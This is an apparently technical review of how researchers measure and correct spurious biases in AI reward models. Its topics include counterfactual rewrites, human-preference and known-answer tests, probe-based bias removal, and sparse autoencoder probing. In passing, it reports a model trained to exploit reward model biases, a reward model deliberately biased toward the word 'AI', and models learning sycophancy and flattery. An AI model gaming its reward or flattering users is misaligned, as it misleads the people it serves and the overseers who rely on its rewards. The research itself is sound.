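The second test used a sentiment classifier in place of a reward model, since the length of a review should hardly affect its sentiment score. Reber and colleagues resampled the reviews until every long one was positive and every short one negative. The raw difference changed greatly, the single-rewrite estimate stayed near zero but drifted downwards, and the RATE estimate did not change. A third test measured the effect of helpfulness on the reward model ArmoRM as helpful responses became increasingly complex. The true effect was unknown but should have stayed the same. Both rewriting methods gave nearly constant estimates, while the raw difference rose.

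### How far the estimates disagree in practice

On ordinary data and several leading reward models, the raw difference was much larger than RATE's estimate for length, complexity and helpfulness, and smaller for sentiment. These gaps can change conclusions about a reward model. For example, NCSOFT trained one to remove biases found in FsfairX-LLaMA3-RM, including length bias. By RATE's estimates, it improved less on length than the raw comparison suggests, and may have started to penalise complexity.

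The paper's appendix prints eight randomly chosen answers from ELI5, a set of plain-language explanations, with ArmoRM's rewards for each version. Their averages show where the disagreement on length comes from:

| Originals | Original | First rewrite | Second rewrite |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four short answers | 0.109 | 0.138 (longer) | 0.134 (shorter again) |
| Four long answers | 0.123 | 0.114 (shorter) | 0.114 (longer again) |

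The raw difference is 0.014, and the estimate is 0.019 with one rewrite and 0.002 with two. Eight answers are too few for a reliable estimate, but the pattern matches the full results. Some of the short originals had missing capitals and run-on lists. GPT-4o fixed these problems when it lengthened the answers and didn't reintroduce them when it shortened the answers again, so most of the gain remained after the extra words were gone. This supports the claim that much of the measured length bias comes from something other than length.

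The long answers complicate the finding that length has no effect. Shortening them lowered their reward by 0.009, and lengthening them again did not raise it. If GPT-4o cut facts when shortening and added padding when lengthening, RATE measured the effect of padding. A researcher looking for a spurious feature may want that, but the finding applies only to the kind of length GPT-4o adds when told to change nothing else.

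### Side effects that do not cancel

Suppose the rewriter's side effects are worth $b_{\text{add}}$ points on average when it adds the attribute and $b_{\text{remove}}$ when it removes it. RATE then converges on

$$\tau + (b_{\text{add}} - b_{\text{remove}}).$$

In the invented example, the rewriter might make the whole response warmer when it adds a compliment and colder when it removes one. If the warmer tone adds 0.3 points to the score, RATE gives 0.8 instead of 0.5, and more data won't correct the error. The vowel test shows that the side effects cancel for vowels. It is weak evidence that they cancel for sentiment or helpfulness, because nobody knows the true effect there and a wrong estimate could be just as steady.

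The method looks weakest for helpfulness. One sample from Reber and colleagues is a list of five hit songs with their chart positions. GPT-4o made it unhelpful by cutting it to one sentence introducing some songs from the 2000s. The songs were then gone, so when GPT-4o was told to make the sentence helpful again, it wrote a friendlier one. The original received a reward of 0.102, the first rewrite 0.059 and the second 0.068. Comparing the original with the first rewrite gives an effect of 0.043 for helpfulness, while comparing the two rewrites gives 0.009.

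The appendix has eight more random samples for helpfulness, and the seven that started out helpful show the same pattern on average. Their mean reward fell from 0.140 to 0.103 after the first rewrite and was 0.102 after the second. It is more likely that GPT-4o could not restore information it had deleted than that ArmoRM gave no reward for helpfulness in those seven. RATE's low estimates for helpfulness may therefore be partly an artefact of the rewriting.

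Side effects that build up with each rewrite cause a different error. If every rewrite adds $c$ points of polish, the first rewrite has $c$ and the second has $2c$. The estimate is then $c$ too high for responses that started with the attribute and $c$ too low for those that started without it. If the two groups are the same size, these errors cancel in the overall average, but the average for each group is still wrong. The errors don't cancel in a study that rewrites in only one direction. For example, *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) used RATE's double rewrite but always amplified the attribute first, then rewrote the result to get the comparison text.

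The second assumption fails if the reward for an attribute depends on the style of the text around it. RATE compares only texts that the rewriter has polished. A reward model might add 0.5 points for a compliment in clean prose and deduct 0.5 for the same compliment in a response full of typos. RATE would estimate +0.5 for both, which has the wrong sign for the response with typos. As with Smith's hand-written phrases, a reward model may score unfamiliar text oddly, though this is a milder concern here.

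A rewrite cannot change an attribute alone if the attribute does not apply to the response. One chatbot had asked a user whether the clothes should be "perfectly square" when folded. The question has no sentiment, and after two rewrites the phrase had become "frustratingly square". GPT-4o also sometimes answered a question it was supposed to rewrite. A response asking what "task rabbit" meant became a description of the company, and its reward rose from 0.077 to 0.108. Reber and colleagues dropped datasets where they saw many ill-defined cases and told GPT-4o not to answer questions. They concede that judging the rewrites remains subjective.

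Their quantitative check compares the rewards of the originals and the second rewrites. If the rewriter had changed only the attribute and then changed it back, the two distributions would match. They did not match for sentiment in the HH data, which proves that the rewriting had side effects but can't show whether those effects cancelled out. A more direct check would count typos, words and facts separately in the rewrites that add the attribute and those that remove it.

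Using human editors doesn't solve the problem either. *An Investigation of the (In)effectiveness of Counterfactually Augmented Data* (Joshi and He, 2021) examines minimal edits that crowdworkers made to change whether one sentence followed from another. The edits covered only some of the relevant ways to do this, and they strengthened two known spurious patterns in the data, one involving negation words and the other involving word overlap between the two sentences.

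### Edits that try to flip a ranking

In *Interpreting Language Reward Models via Contrastive Explanations*, Jiang, Bewley and colleagues (2024) edited responses for a different purpose, to explain why a reward model ranked one response above another. They listed 15 attributes, such as correctness, verbosity and harmlessness. For each attribute, GPT-4o picked out the relevant words in a response, then changed the response around those words, either making the preferred response worse or making the rejected one better. They scored the edited response against the other original and called the edit a counterfactual if the ranking flipped and a semifactual if it didn't. An attribute's preference flip rate is the share of its comparisons that flip.

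One result suggests that flip rates reflect real differences between reward models. Only one of three small reward models had trained on the harmlessness part of the HH data. When edits made the preferred responses in that data worse, this model was most sensitive to harmlessness and a few related attributes, and its sensitivity profile differed from those of the other two.

As a test of single attributes, however, the design deliberately violates RATE's first assumption. GPT-4o is prompted to make the response better or worse on the attribute and also better or worse overall than the other response, so side effects change quality in the same direction as the edit. Jiang and colleagues ranked the attributes by flip rate, once for worsened responses and once for improved ones. The rank correlation between the two lists was only 0.03 to 0.49 across models and datasets.

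When an edit to the preferred response flips the ranking, that is weak evidence that the named attribute mattered, because almost any damage to a good response can make it lose first place. As a baseline, GPT-4o also made 15 random changes to each response, without targeting any attribute. At least one random change to the preferred response flipped the ranking in 64% to 86% of comparisons, depending on the dataset, while edits aimed at attributes did so in 76% to 83%. Improving a rejected response enough to flip the ranking is harder, and targeted edits did this clearly more often than random ones, in 98% of comparisons versus 23% on the helpfulness data.

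The most convincing finding came from a much smaller edit. GPT-4o often made responses like "What do you mean?" less appropriate by inserting "the hell". In 110 such pairs, a 1.4-billion-parameter reward model scored the rude version higher 75% of the time. Two smaller models did so in 51% and 56% of pairs, which is close to even, and two newer models with 8 billion parameters did so in 30% and 15%. Only the 75% result is good evidence that a model rewards rudeness. Adding two words changes little else about a response, so a second rewrite would add almost nothing.

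Flip counts also include changes caused by rewording alone. In *Compared to What?*, Yang, Levy and colleagues (2026) swapped the patient's gender in 919 medical exam questions, and the language model DeepSeek-R1 changed 14.9% of its answers. When they only paraphrased one sentence, it changed 14.1%, a difference that was not statistically significant. They recommend comparing every targeted edit with a harmless paraphrase that changes about as many words. RATE needs this control less because it averages signed differences, so random increases and decreases tend to cancel, whereas noise can only increase a flip rate or an average of absolute changes.

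### Edits by rule

Another way to avoid a rewriter's side effects is to edit responses with fixed rules. *DynaCF* (Liu, Miao and colleagues, 2026) applies such rules to the preferred response in each training pair. The rules strip headings and bullets, delete repeated sentences and filler, shorten responses that are much longer than the rejected one, or replace confident stock phrases with neutral ones. If an edit greatly changes the reward model's margin between the two responses, the pair gets less weight in training.

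Each edited response must pass several checks before the reward model scores it:

- It must not be empty or identical to the original.
- It must share at least 55% of its tokens with the original, or 75% for code and 85% for mathematics.
- In code and mathematics, it must keep every number.

If no edit passes, the pair keeps its full weight. This method raised a 4-billion-parameter reward model's accuracy on the hard comparisons of RM-Bench, a reward model benchmark, from 41.3% to 50.0%. The improvement is indirect evidence that the edits identify something worth correcting.

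The checks limit how much an edit changes but don't test whether it changes the meaning. Deleting "not" from "Do not mix bleach with vinegar" keeps five of the six words and would pass the overlap check. The paper acknowledges that its edits may sometimes alter useful content. It measures the absolute change in margin and has no paraphrase control, so some of the measured sensitivity may be noise. Rules work for attributes that a program can recognise, such as bullets, but not for sycophancy, which a program can't reduce by deleting characters.

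*VoirDire* (2026), which applies rewrites to LLM judges, separates accidental changes to the quality under evaluation from other unintended changes. It requires both to be small compared with the intended change, so checks don't have to remove every error. An edit that inserts two words meets this standard more easily than one that makes an answer "more helpful".

### Pairs written from scratch

Researchers can also have a language model write both versions instead of editing an existing response. Hahm, Hadfield-Menell and Lee (2026) did this in *Alignment Tampering* to test whether a reward model had learned to reward the word "AI". To create this bias, they trained a language model so that its good responses tended to mention "AI" and its bad ones did not. GPT-4.1 ranked samples from this model by helpfulness and harmlessness, and they trained the reward model on the rankings. For each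 of 1,000 prompts, they then asked GPT-4.1-mini in a single request for a neutral response and an otherwise equal one that used "AI" frequently. The reward model gave the responses with the keyword 5.84 points on average and the others 5.23, and it scored the keyword version higher in 76.9% of pairs.

Neither response is an edited original, so the method doesn't compare raw text with polished text. But the two responses match in content only if the instruction to keep everything else equal is followed, and nothing corrects for differences when it isn't. Working "AI" into a response about cooking probably makes it worse. When Hahm and colleagues gave GPT-4.1 pairs that differed mainly in the keyword, the model preferred the version without the keyword 79.4% of the time. If the keyword responses were worse in other ways too, the gap of 0.61 points probably understates the reward for the word.

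As a control, Hahm and colleagues gave the same 1,000 pairs to four reward models that had never seen the biased data, and the keyword version won only 12.9% to 30.3% of the time. Any accidental differences between the responses were the same for all five models, so the high win rate must come from the fifth model, which was trained on the biased data. This control can show that one reward model treats the keyword differently from others, but it can't measure the effect in points.

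Another option is to correct statistically for other differences between the texts. Feldman, Venugopal and colleagues (2026) do this in *Causal Effect Estimation with Latent Textual Treatments*, where they vary an attribute by steering SAE features while a language model writes. They found that estimates without the correction were substantially biased.

The four outside models also give a real example of a raw difference with the wrong sign. In the matched pairs, a Skywork reward model gave responses with "AI" an average of 3.18 points and those without it 7.70. On responses sampled from the biased language model, the averages were −6.34 with the keyword and −37.4 without it. The keyword appeared to add 31 points because that language model used it in its better answers. All four models showed the same reversal, and best-of-N sampling made the keyword more common even though none of the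 four rewarded it.

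## Testing named biases against human preferences and correct answers

Two studies tested whether reward models give undeserved extra reward for attributes that researchers already suspected. Bharadwaj and colleagues compared the models' choices with those of people who were asked which version of a response they preferred. Fein and colleagues mostly used questions with known correct answers.

### Five attributes and three raters

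Bharadwaj and colleagues tested length, structure (mainly lists), jargon, sycophancy and vagueness (many broad claims instead of a few specific ones). They used 100 questions for each attribute. The questions for length, structure and jargon came from Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare chatbots. The sycophancy questions each express an opinion, for example that modern art is lazy compared with classical techniques, so that the chatbot has a view to agree with. The vagueness questions are about research on language processing, where a broad answer is clearly worse. GPT-4o answered each question, and RATE's double rewrite produced one version of each answer with more of the attribute and one with less.

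Three people judged each pair, and the majority decided. Paid participants in the US and UK judged the pairs for four of the attributes. The vagueness questions needed expertise, so the researchers judged those pairs themselves. The researchers also scored the pairs with four reward models of 2 to 27 billion parameters, all trained on the same 80,000 preference pairs from the Skywork collection.

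Let $m_i$ be 1 if the reward model gives the higher score to the version with more of the attribute in pair $i$, and let $h_i$ be 1 if most raters chose that version. Bharadwaj and colleagues report two quantities:

$$\text{skew} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_i m_i, \qquad \text{miscalibration} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_i |m_i - h_i|$$

Miscalibration is the share of pairs on which the reward model and the majority disagree. It averaged 39.4%, with more than 50% for jargon and vagueness and 12.6% for structure. The skews help to explain these figures:

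| Attribute | Reward models chose the version with more | People chose it | All three raters agreed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Structure | 89.5% | about as often | 42% |
| Length | 60.1% | 33.7% | 16% |
| Vagueness | about 61% | much less often | 57% |
| Jargon | 47.5% | 20.9% | 32% |
| Sycophancy | a little less often than people | about 50% | 22% |

The last column follows from the published agreement rates, which count a two-to-one vote as two-thirds agreement.

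The reward models' clearest mistake was on length, where they usually scored the longer version higher although people usually chose the shorter one. They had no general preference for jargon, since they scored the version with jargon higher slightly less than half the time, but they failed to match people's strong dislike of it.

The reward models disagreed with the majority on 40.6% of the sycophancy pairs, but this means little because the raters agreed with each other no more often than they would by chance. They all agreed on 22% of pairs, compared with the 25% expected if each rater had picked a response at random. If the majority vote is close to a coin toss, any reward model will disagree with it about half the time, however good it is. The votes on length were just as noisy, but the majority rejected the longer version in two-thirds of pairs, which is too often to be chance.

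The raters agreed most about vagueness, but they were the researchers, who knew which version was supposed to be worse. In the published example, the vague response is a bulleted list with headings, while the specific one is in paragraphs. These reward models strongly favoured structure, so formatting could explain part of their preference for vague answers.

### When raters share the bias

People and reward models both preferred structured responses, so the reward models were right if human preference is the standard. Lists may be more useful because they are easy to scan. But people may also favor tidy formatting without reading closely, and a reward model trained on their choices would learn to favor it too. The agreement is consistent with both explanations. A better test would measure whether people remember or understand more from the list than from the prose.

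Raters can also pass on a bias even when most of their choices go against it. *The State of HUMAINE*, a 2026 report by Prolific, which supplied the paid raters, covers more than 100,000 human comparisons. It found that people reward substance over flattery by 2.5 to 1, but that models still learn sycophancy from their pooled preferences. This can happen because a reward model can learn a large weight for substance and a small one for flattery, and reinforcement learning can exploit both.

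Using an LLM judge instead of people would have made the problem worse here. The three chatbots that Bharadwaj and colleagues tried as judges chose the sycophantic version in roughly 75% to 85% of pairs.

Bharadwaj and colleagues examined 2,500 of the training pairs to see where the reward models' preferences came from. When only one response was structured, it was preferred 65.5% of the time, and when only one contained jargon, it was preferred 54.4% of the time. They also correlated the amount of each attribute in the edited pairs with the choices made by people and by the reward models. For length, the correlation was −0.09 for people and 0.67 for the reward models. The averages across all five attributes were −0.12 for people and 0.36 for the reward models. They concluded that reward models often turn weak patterns in the data into strong preferences.

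That is convincing for length but less so for jargon and structure, the two attributes with the clearest imbalance in the data. The reward models chose jargon less often on the edited pairs than it was chosen in the training data. They chose structure far more often than it was chosen in the training data, but so did the human raters, probably because the edited pairs had fewer other differences to influence the choice.

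Bharadwaj and colleagues also fine-tuned the reward models on new pairs, in which GPT-4o had added the attribute to a rejected response that was still labeled as rejected. Disagreement with people fell by 22.8 points for vagueness and 17.1 for jargon. It fell by 3.4 points for length and rose by about 4 points for structure and sycophancy, but all three changes were within the margin of error. The experiment shows that more training can change these preferences. Showing that the imbalance in the data caused them would require training a reward model on data without that imbalance.

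### Questions with known answers

A reward model that scores a wrong answer above a correct one has made a mistake, whatever human raters prefer. Fein and colleagues tested five reward models for such mistakes. Three were from the Skywork-Reward-V2 family, built on Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen3 8B and Qwen3 0.6B. The other two were an Allen Institute for AI model, also built on Llama 3.1, and the older DeBERTa model. The questions came from GSM8K (school maths), MMLU (exam questions in 57 subjects), PlausibleQA (questions with believable wrong answers) and BigBench (mixed reasoning tasks).

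In the earlier school maths test of length, the concise correct answers averaged 171 words, the wrong answers 184 and the wordy correct answers 477. The table gives the share of questions on which each reward model scored the correct answer above the wrong one. The last column shows the result after an intervention described below.

| Reward model | Concise correct answer | Wordy correct answer | Wordy, after the intervention |
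|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 49.5% | 83.7% | 46.6% |
| Skywork, Qwen 0.6B | 79.3% | 67.5% | 75.9% |
| Skywork, Qwen 8B | 84.9% | 71.0% | 81.4% |
| Skywork, Llama 8B | 75.2% | 67.7% | 69.8% |
| Allen Institute, Llama 8B | 81.2% | 56.2% | 75.5% |

A reader could fairly score a correct 477-word solution to a school maths problem lower for its length, but not lower than a wrong solution.

To test for overconfidence, Fein and colleagues put "I'm not entirely sure, but I think" in front of an answer. When they hedged the correct answer this way, the reward models picked it over a plainly stated wrong one 22.6 percentage points less often on average. They also compared hedged and plain versions of the same wrong answer, assuming the hedged one is better. Most people would agree, but that is a value judgement the answer key can't confirm. The Skywork model built on Llama scored the hedged version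 higher on only 0.7% of the maths questions.

The sycophancy test added a line in which the user suggests an answer. Fein and colleagues kept only questions that the reward model got right without the suggestion. When the user suggested a wrong answer, the reward models favored it on 24% (Skywork, Qwen 8B) to 63% (DeBERTa) of questions, with the Allen Institute model at 58%. When the user suggested the correct answer, the models should have favored it every time, but the rate ranged from 60% (DeBERTa) to 99.6%. Adding a correct suggestion therefore made DeBERTa get many questions wrong, which looks more like general instability than deference to users.

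This is a narrow kind of sycophancy. A reward model could resist false suggestions about arithmetic and still reward flattery about modern art.

Fein and colleagues also tested the effect of answer order by moving the correct option between positions A and D and measuring how much accuracy varied. On maths questions, the standard deviation across positions was 27.7 points for DeBERTa and 7.6 for the Skywork model built on Llama, though the Skywork model varied by less than a point on MMLU. DeBERTa favoured the last option, while the other four models favoured the first over the last. Moving an option changes nothing else, so this test isolates the effect of position unusually well. However, developers rarely train reward models on multiple-choice questions, and the effect may be smaller in ordinary chats.

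Correct answers were no help with the fifth bias, a preference for the style of particular language models. Fein and colleagues measured how typical a response $y$ is of language model $m$ by comparing its log-probability per byte under that model, $s_m$, with the median for nine other models:

$$\Delta s_m(x,y) = s_m(y \mid x) - \operatorname{median}_{p \neq m}\, s_p(y \mid x)$$

They correlated this with the reward over 4,800 responses. The average size of the correlation was only about 0.1, but for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct it was between 0.18 and 0.37 with all five reward models.

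This evidence is much weaker than the rest. The correlation pools responses to different prompts, and no edit changes the style of a response while keeping its quality the same. Text typical of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct may be better than average, which would explain why reward models from three developers all scored it higher. Rewriting the same answers in another model's style would be a fairer test.

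### Removing a direction from the activations

Fein and colleagues also tried to correct the biases inside the reward model. They used a linear probe, which here is a single direction in the activations that separates texts with a property from texts without it. They chose this type of probe because it had been the best at detecting known concepts in a benchmark that also tested SAEs. For hedging, the method works as follows:

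1. Write many answers in two versions, one hedged and one plain, and record the vector $\mathbf{h}$ that the reward layer receives for each.
2. Average the vectors for each version, subtract the plain average from the hedged one, and scale the result to length 1. This is the probe direction $\mathbf{p}$.
3. For a new response, calculate $\mathbf{p}\cdot\mathbf{h}$, which measures how far its vector points in the hedging direction.
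4. Subtract that component and pass what remains to the reward layer.

With $\alpha$ as the strength of the removal, normally 1, the new vector is

$$\mathbf{h}' = \mathbf{h} - \alpha(\mathbf{p}\cdot\mathbf{h})\,\mathbf{p}.$$

If the reward layer is linear with weights $\mathbf{w}$, the new reward is

$$r' = r - \alpha(\mathbf{p}\cdot\mathbf{h})(\mathbf{w}\cdot\mathbf{p}).$$

This is the same calculation as ablating an SAE feature at that layer, with $\mathbf{p}\cdot\mathbf{h}$ in place of the feature's strength. Unlike with an SAE, researchers must know which property they want before they can write the examples, so the method can correct a suspected bias but can't find a new one.

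Suppose, with invented numbers, that $\mathbf{w}\cdot\mathbf{p} = -1$, so each unit of hedging costs one point:

| Answer | Reward | $\mathbf{p}\cdot\mathbf{h}$ | Reward after removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct, plain | 3.0 | 0.5 | 3.5 |
| Correct, hedged | 1.0 | 2.5 | 3.5 |
| Wrong, plain | 1.5 | 0.5 | 2.0 |

Before the removal, the wrong answer beats the hedged correct one. Afterwards both correct answers beat it.

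The removal worked best for hedging. The average penalty for hedging a correct answer fell from 22.6 points to about zero, and the remaining preference was sensible. On MMLU, the Skywork model built on Llama had favoured plain answers over hedged ones almost every time. After the removal, it favoured the plain version on 65% of the questions it ranked correctly and 34% of those it got wrong.

The length probe closed most of the gap for three of the newer models and removed DeBERTa's preference for wordy answers, but it did not significantly change the Skywork model built on Llama. Results for answer order were mixed. On maths questions, DeBERTa's variation fell from 27.7 to 4.3 points, while the same Skywork model did not improve. With the corrections combined, average accuracy on RewardBench 2, a general test of reward models, fell slightly, from 70.1% to 69.3%.

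Removal can also delete useful information. In a related test, Fein and colleagues added a low, medium or high confidence label to each answer and measured how strongly the reward models' preference for high confidence correlated with getting the question right. Removing the label directions raised this correlation from 0.18 to 0.39 for the larger Qwen model but lowered it from 0.35 to 0.13 for the Skywork model built on Llama. Removing them at half strength left the Skywork model's correlation unchanged.

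The method could not remove sycophancy alone because the probe had found agreement in general. On BigBench, the removal cut the larger Qwen model's agreement with mistaken users from 36.5% to 16.0%. But on questions the model had got wrong by itself, it also cut agreement with users who were right, from 57.0% to 16.8%. When Fein and colleagues trained classifiers to tell harmful agreement from helpful agreement, the classifiers scored between 0.49 and 0.77 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Classifiers that told hedged answers from plain ones scored 0.81 to 1.00. Removing only harmful agreement would require the reward model to represent clearly whether the user is right.

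Fein and colleagues also consider model-specific style too complex for a linear correction, but their classifier results support this less strongly. Removing one direction lowered the classifier scores for style from between 0.66 and 0.85 to between 0.53 and 0.62. For answer order, which they call a simple bias, the scores in two of the reward models fell from about 0.65 to 0.52.

### Why a fix for one bias calls for new tests of the others

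Lamparth and colleagues, who include Fein, later showed that correcting one bias can strengthen another. Their clearest example is the length penalty mentioned earlier. They trained a small Llama model with the Llama-based Skywork reward model and subtracted $\lambda$ points from the reward for every 100 tokens. They set $\lambda$ to 0, 4 or 8 and did four training runs for each value.

As the penalty rose, the average response shrank from 204 to 170 tokens. The confidence the model expressed in its answers rose from 0.80 to 0.84, while its accuracy on TriviaQA, a set of open-ended factual questions, fell from 56% to 41%. Without the penalty, confidence and TriviaQA accuracy stayed at their starting levels during training, so the penalty caused the change. Accuracy on MMLU, which is multiple-choice, did not change, so a test using only multiple-choice questions would have missed the drop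 in accuracy.

This is probably because hedging adds words. A model under pressure to be brief can shorten its answers by leaving out hedges, and the reward model already favoured answers without them.

A simple case from their proof makes the mechanism exact. Suppose the features of the starting model's responses follow a normal distribution with covariance matrix $\Sigma$, and the reward is a weighted sum of those features with weights $\mathbf{c}$. The optimal policy then shifts the average features by $\Sigma\mathbf{c}/\beta$, where $\beta$ is the strength of the penalty for drifting from the starting model. If a fix removes the weight $c_i$ on feature $i$, the average of another feature $j$ changes by

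$$\Delta_j = -\frac{c_i\,\Sigma_{ji}}{\beta}.$$

Let $i$ be length and $j$ confidence. If the reward model favours length, $c_i$ is positive. If the starting model's longer responses tend to be less confident, $\Sigma_{ji}$ is negative. Removing the length bias then raises confidence, even though the reward for confidence is unchanged. If the two features are uncorrelated in the starting model's responses, removing the length bias doesn't affect confidence.

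The covariance depends on what the starting model writes, and a fixed set of test responses needn't reflect that. Lamparth and colleagues used this to prove that no score on a fixed test set is enough to establish that a fix will work. They constructed four starting models for which every such score is identical. The fix works cleanly with one, works but shifts some of the bias to a different feature with another, and leads to worse responses with the other two. The proof holds even if the evaluator knows the true reward of every test response.

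They also retested a published length correction on Fein and colleagues' five reward models. Across all prompts, it cut the average size of the correlation between length and reward from 0.316 to 0.037. Within individual prompts, however, it left the four newer models favouring shorter responses, and three of them had a stronger length bias than before. The within-prompt correlation is the relevant one for best-of-N sampling, which compares responses to the same prompt. Fein and colleagues' probe did better, but with the Allen Institute model it still led best-of-N sampling to choose worse responses than before.

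Lamparth and colleagues examined 30 published works on reducing such biases and found none that measured enough other features to rule out this kind of substitution. They recommend using the corrected reward model for best-of-N sampling or a short training run, with at least two different starting models, and measuring length, confidence and sycophancy in the responses as well as correctness. Sycophancy is worth measuring because it is also tied to length. In 14,375 responses to Reddit posts whose authors other users had judged to be at fault, the responses that endorsed the author were about 125 characters shorter. The length penalty did not significantly increase sycophancy in their training runs, but it might with another starting model. Good results on all these measures would still not rule out a shift to a feature that nobody measured.

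## Do sparse autoencoders beat simpler methods? Three tests

In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) list Smith and Brinkmann's study among the few cases in which SAEs had seemed to help with a practical task. They note that each case rests on a single example, and they instead looked for an advantage across more than a hundred datasets. A smaller study from 2026 used an SAE to separate high-reward from low-reward reasoning, then checked what the separation meant. In the third test, Anthropic had teams investigate a language model it had trained to exploit invented reward model biases.

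### Adding SAEs to the toolkit

Kantamneni and colleagues tested SAEs on probing, which means training a classifier to detect a property of a text from a language model's activations. They hoped SAEs would help when examples were scarce or mislabelled, because a classifier that uses a few meaningful features has fewer ways to go wrong than one that uses thousands of raw activations.

Each of their 113 datasets consists of texts with yes-or-no labels. The labels range from easy to predict, such as whether an athlete plays basketball, to hard, such as whether a headline ran on the front page. For each text, they recorded the activations of Gemma-2-9B, an open language model from Google, at the last token. They then trained five standard methods, including logistic regression and small neural networks, to predict the label from these activations. Logistic regression multiplies each activation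 by a weight, adds up the results and converts the sum into a probability.

The SAE probes took three steps:

1. Pass the activations through an SAE to get the strength of every feature.
2. Average each feature's strength over the "yes" texts and over the "no" texts, and keep the 16 or 128 features with the largest difference.
3. Train logistic regression on those features alone.

They scored every method by AUC, the probability that it ranks a random "yes" text above a random "no" text. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect classifier gives 1.

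Anyone who tries many SAE probes and reports whichever did best on the test texts will report some lucky ones. To avoid this, Kantamneni and colleagues imagined a practitioner with a "quiver of arrows", a set of methods from which to choose one before seeing the test data. The practitioner trains every method, picks the one with the highest AUC on a separate validation set, and only then scores it on the test set. They ran this procedure once with a quiver $P$ of baselines and once with the SAE probes $S$ added. The value of SAEs on a dataset is the difference:

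$$\Delta = \text{AUC}_{\text{test}}\big(m^*(P \cup S)\big) - \text{AUC}_{\text{test}}\big(m^*(P)\big), \qquad m^*(Q) = \underset{m \in Q}{\operatorname{argmax}}\ \text{AUC}_{\text{val}}(m)$$

Two invented datasets show how this differs from choosing by test score:

| | Best baseline (validation, test) | SAE probe (validation, test) | Change, choosing by validation | Change, choosing by test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
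| Dataset A | 0.90, 0.89 | 0.92, 0.87 | −0.02 | 0 |
| Dataset B | 0.90, 0.89 | 0.88, 0.91 | 0 | +0.02 |

Choosing the method by test score can never make adding SAEs look harmful, because the baseline is always one of the options. The quiver approach can reveal harm because it chooses by validation score, and a method that does well in validation sometimes scores poorly on the test.

With plenty of balanced data, an SAE probe had the best validation score on 14 of the 113 datasets, and adding SAE probes slightly lowered the average test AUC. This was expected, because an SAE loses some of the information in the activations. Kantamneni and colleagues also tested harder conditions, where SAEs again gave no average improvement. They cut the training data to as few as two examples, varied the share of "yes" texts from 5% to 95%, flipped up to half of the training labels, and, for eight datasets,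 tested on texts of a different kind from the training texts. In the last two conditions, validation scores are a poor guide to test scores, so they compared a single SAE probe directly with logistic regression, which did better on average.

The quiver test may be slightly unfair to SAEs, because each added SAE probe is another chance to select a probe that did well in validation by luck. That can't explain the result, though, since the best SAE probe also did worse than the best baseline when Kantamneni and colleagues compared them directly.

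One failure shows how a feature's label can mislead. A feature labelled as responding to mentions of living rooms responded to the English words rather than the concept. It detected "living room" in English sentences almost perfectly, with an AUC of 0.999, but on French translations its AUC fell to 0.64, and it wasn't active on the French phrase at all.

Samuel Marks, who led Anthropic's auditing game (and is not the Marks who studied learned feedback in 2023), objected that probing is a poor test of SAEs because it tests whether classifiers generalise better when they depend on only a few concepts. He thought even a flawless SAE might show no advantage. Kantamneni and colleagues concede much of this. A member of Google DeepMind's interpretability team replied that when linear probes clearly beat SAEs, the result still counts against SAEs because it suggests they missed the concept. That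 team had also found that linear probes beat SAEs at detecting harmful requests.

The average AUC matters less for finding unknown biases than either side's argument implies because, as Peng and colleagues stress, probes only detect known concepts. But Kantamneni and colleagues also found two faults in their datasets that nobody had named in advance, which is much closer to finding a spurious feature.

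### A stray full stop and some bad grammar labels

The first fault was in a dataset of texts written by people and by ChatGPT. One SAE feature told them apart with an AUC of 0.82. The feature was labelled automatically as relating to statistical data and measurements, but it was mainly active on full stops and other punctuation. Kantamneni and colleagues therefore checked how the texts ended, and found that the AI texts more often ended in a full stop and the human texts more often in a space. A classifier could therefore do well on this dataset without learning anything about how AI writes.

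They then tried to find the same fault without an SAE. They ran the logistic regression classifier trained on this dataset over 2.8 million tokens of general text and listed the tokens with the highest average scores. At least six of the top ten contained a full stop, which would have given anyone reading the list good reason to check the punctuation.

The second fault was in CoLA, a collection of English sentences labelled as grammatical or ungrammatical. One SAE feature seemed to respond to ungrammatical text. It was strongly active on some sentences that CoLA labels as grammatical, such as "He will can go", and most of these were plainly ungrammatical. Logistic regression again revealed the same fault. The sentences labelled grammatical that it most confidently classified as ungrammatical included "Rub the cloth on the baby torn", and one sentence appeared in the top five for both methods.

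Kantamneni and colleagues measured the problem by having three language models judge 1,000 CoLA sentences and taking the majority vote as the correct answer. The vote differed from 25% of the labels. When CoLA's creators did a similar check with native speakers, the disagreement was 13%, so the language models probably flagged too many labels as wrong. One of the five sentences that most strongly activated the SAE feature was "Gilgamesh wanted to seduce Ishtar, and seduce Ishtar he did". The sentence is literary but correct English, as CoLA labeled it, and the three language models were wrong to reject it.

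The single SAE feature's one advantage here was its accuracy on the sentences whose labels the vote had overturned. A probe with 128 SAE features came second, and logistic regression was well behind. A likely reason is that logistic regression has thousands of weights that can fit the labelling errors, while a classifier with a single feature can do little more than set a threshold.

However, this doesn't make the feature a better judge of grammar. Over all the sentences, the feature, both probes and CoLA's own labels had about the same accuracy. Let $m$ be a classifier's accuracy on the mislabelled quarter and $c$ its accuracy on the rest. Its overall accuracy is

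$$a = 0.25\,m + 0.75\,c.$$

CoLA's labels have $m = 0$ and $c = 1$, which gives 75% accuracy. Another classifier with the same overall accuracy must lose one point on the correctly labelled sentences for every three it gains on the mislabelled ones. For example, $m = 45\%$ requires $c = 85\%$. Such a classifier would disagree with the labels on 22.5% of all sentences, and half of those disagreements would be real labelling errors. This proportion is the same for every classifier with 75% accuracy, but the SAE feature disagreed with the labels more often. Someone checking its disagreements by hand would find more of the errors, but would also have to read more false alarms.

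In both cases Kantamneni and colleagues used logistic regression after they had found the answer with the SAE. They showed that the simpler method's output contains the evidence, but they didn't test whether someone with only that output would have spotted it. Kantamneni and Engels say in *Takeaways from Our Recent Work on SAE Probing* (2025) that using the SAE was considerably easier in practice, partly because a public website already had descriptions of the features.

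Kantamneni and Engels also think their simpler method would fail on some datasets. Logistic regression combines all the useful cues into one score, so the list of top tokens mostly reflects the strongest cue. If the full stop had been only the second or third most useful cue, it might not have appeared near the top. An SAE ranks features separately, so a weaker cue still has its own entry in the list.

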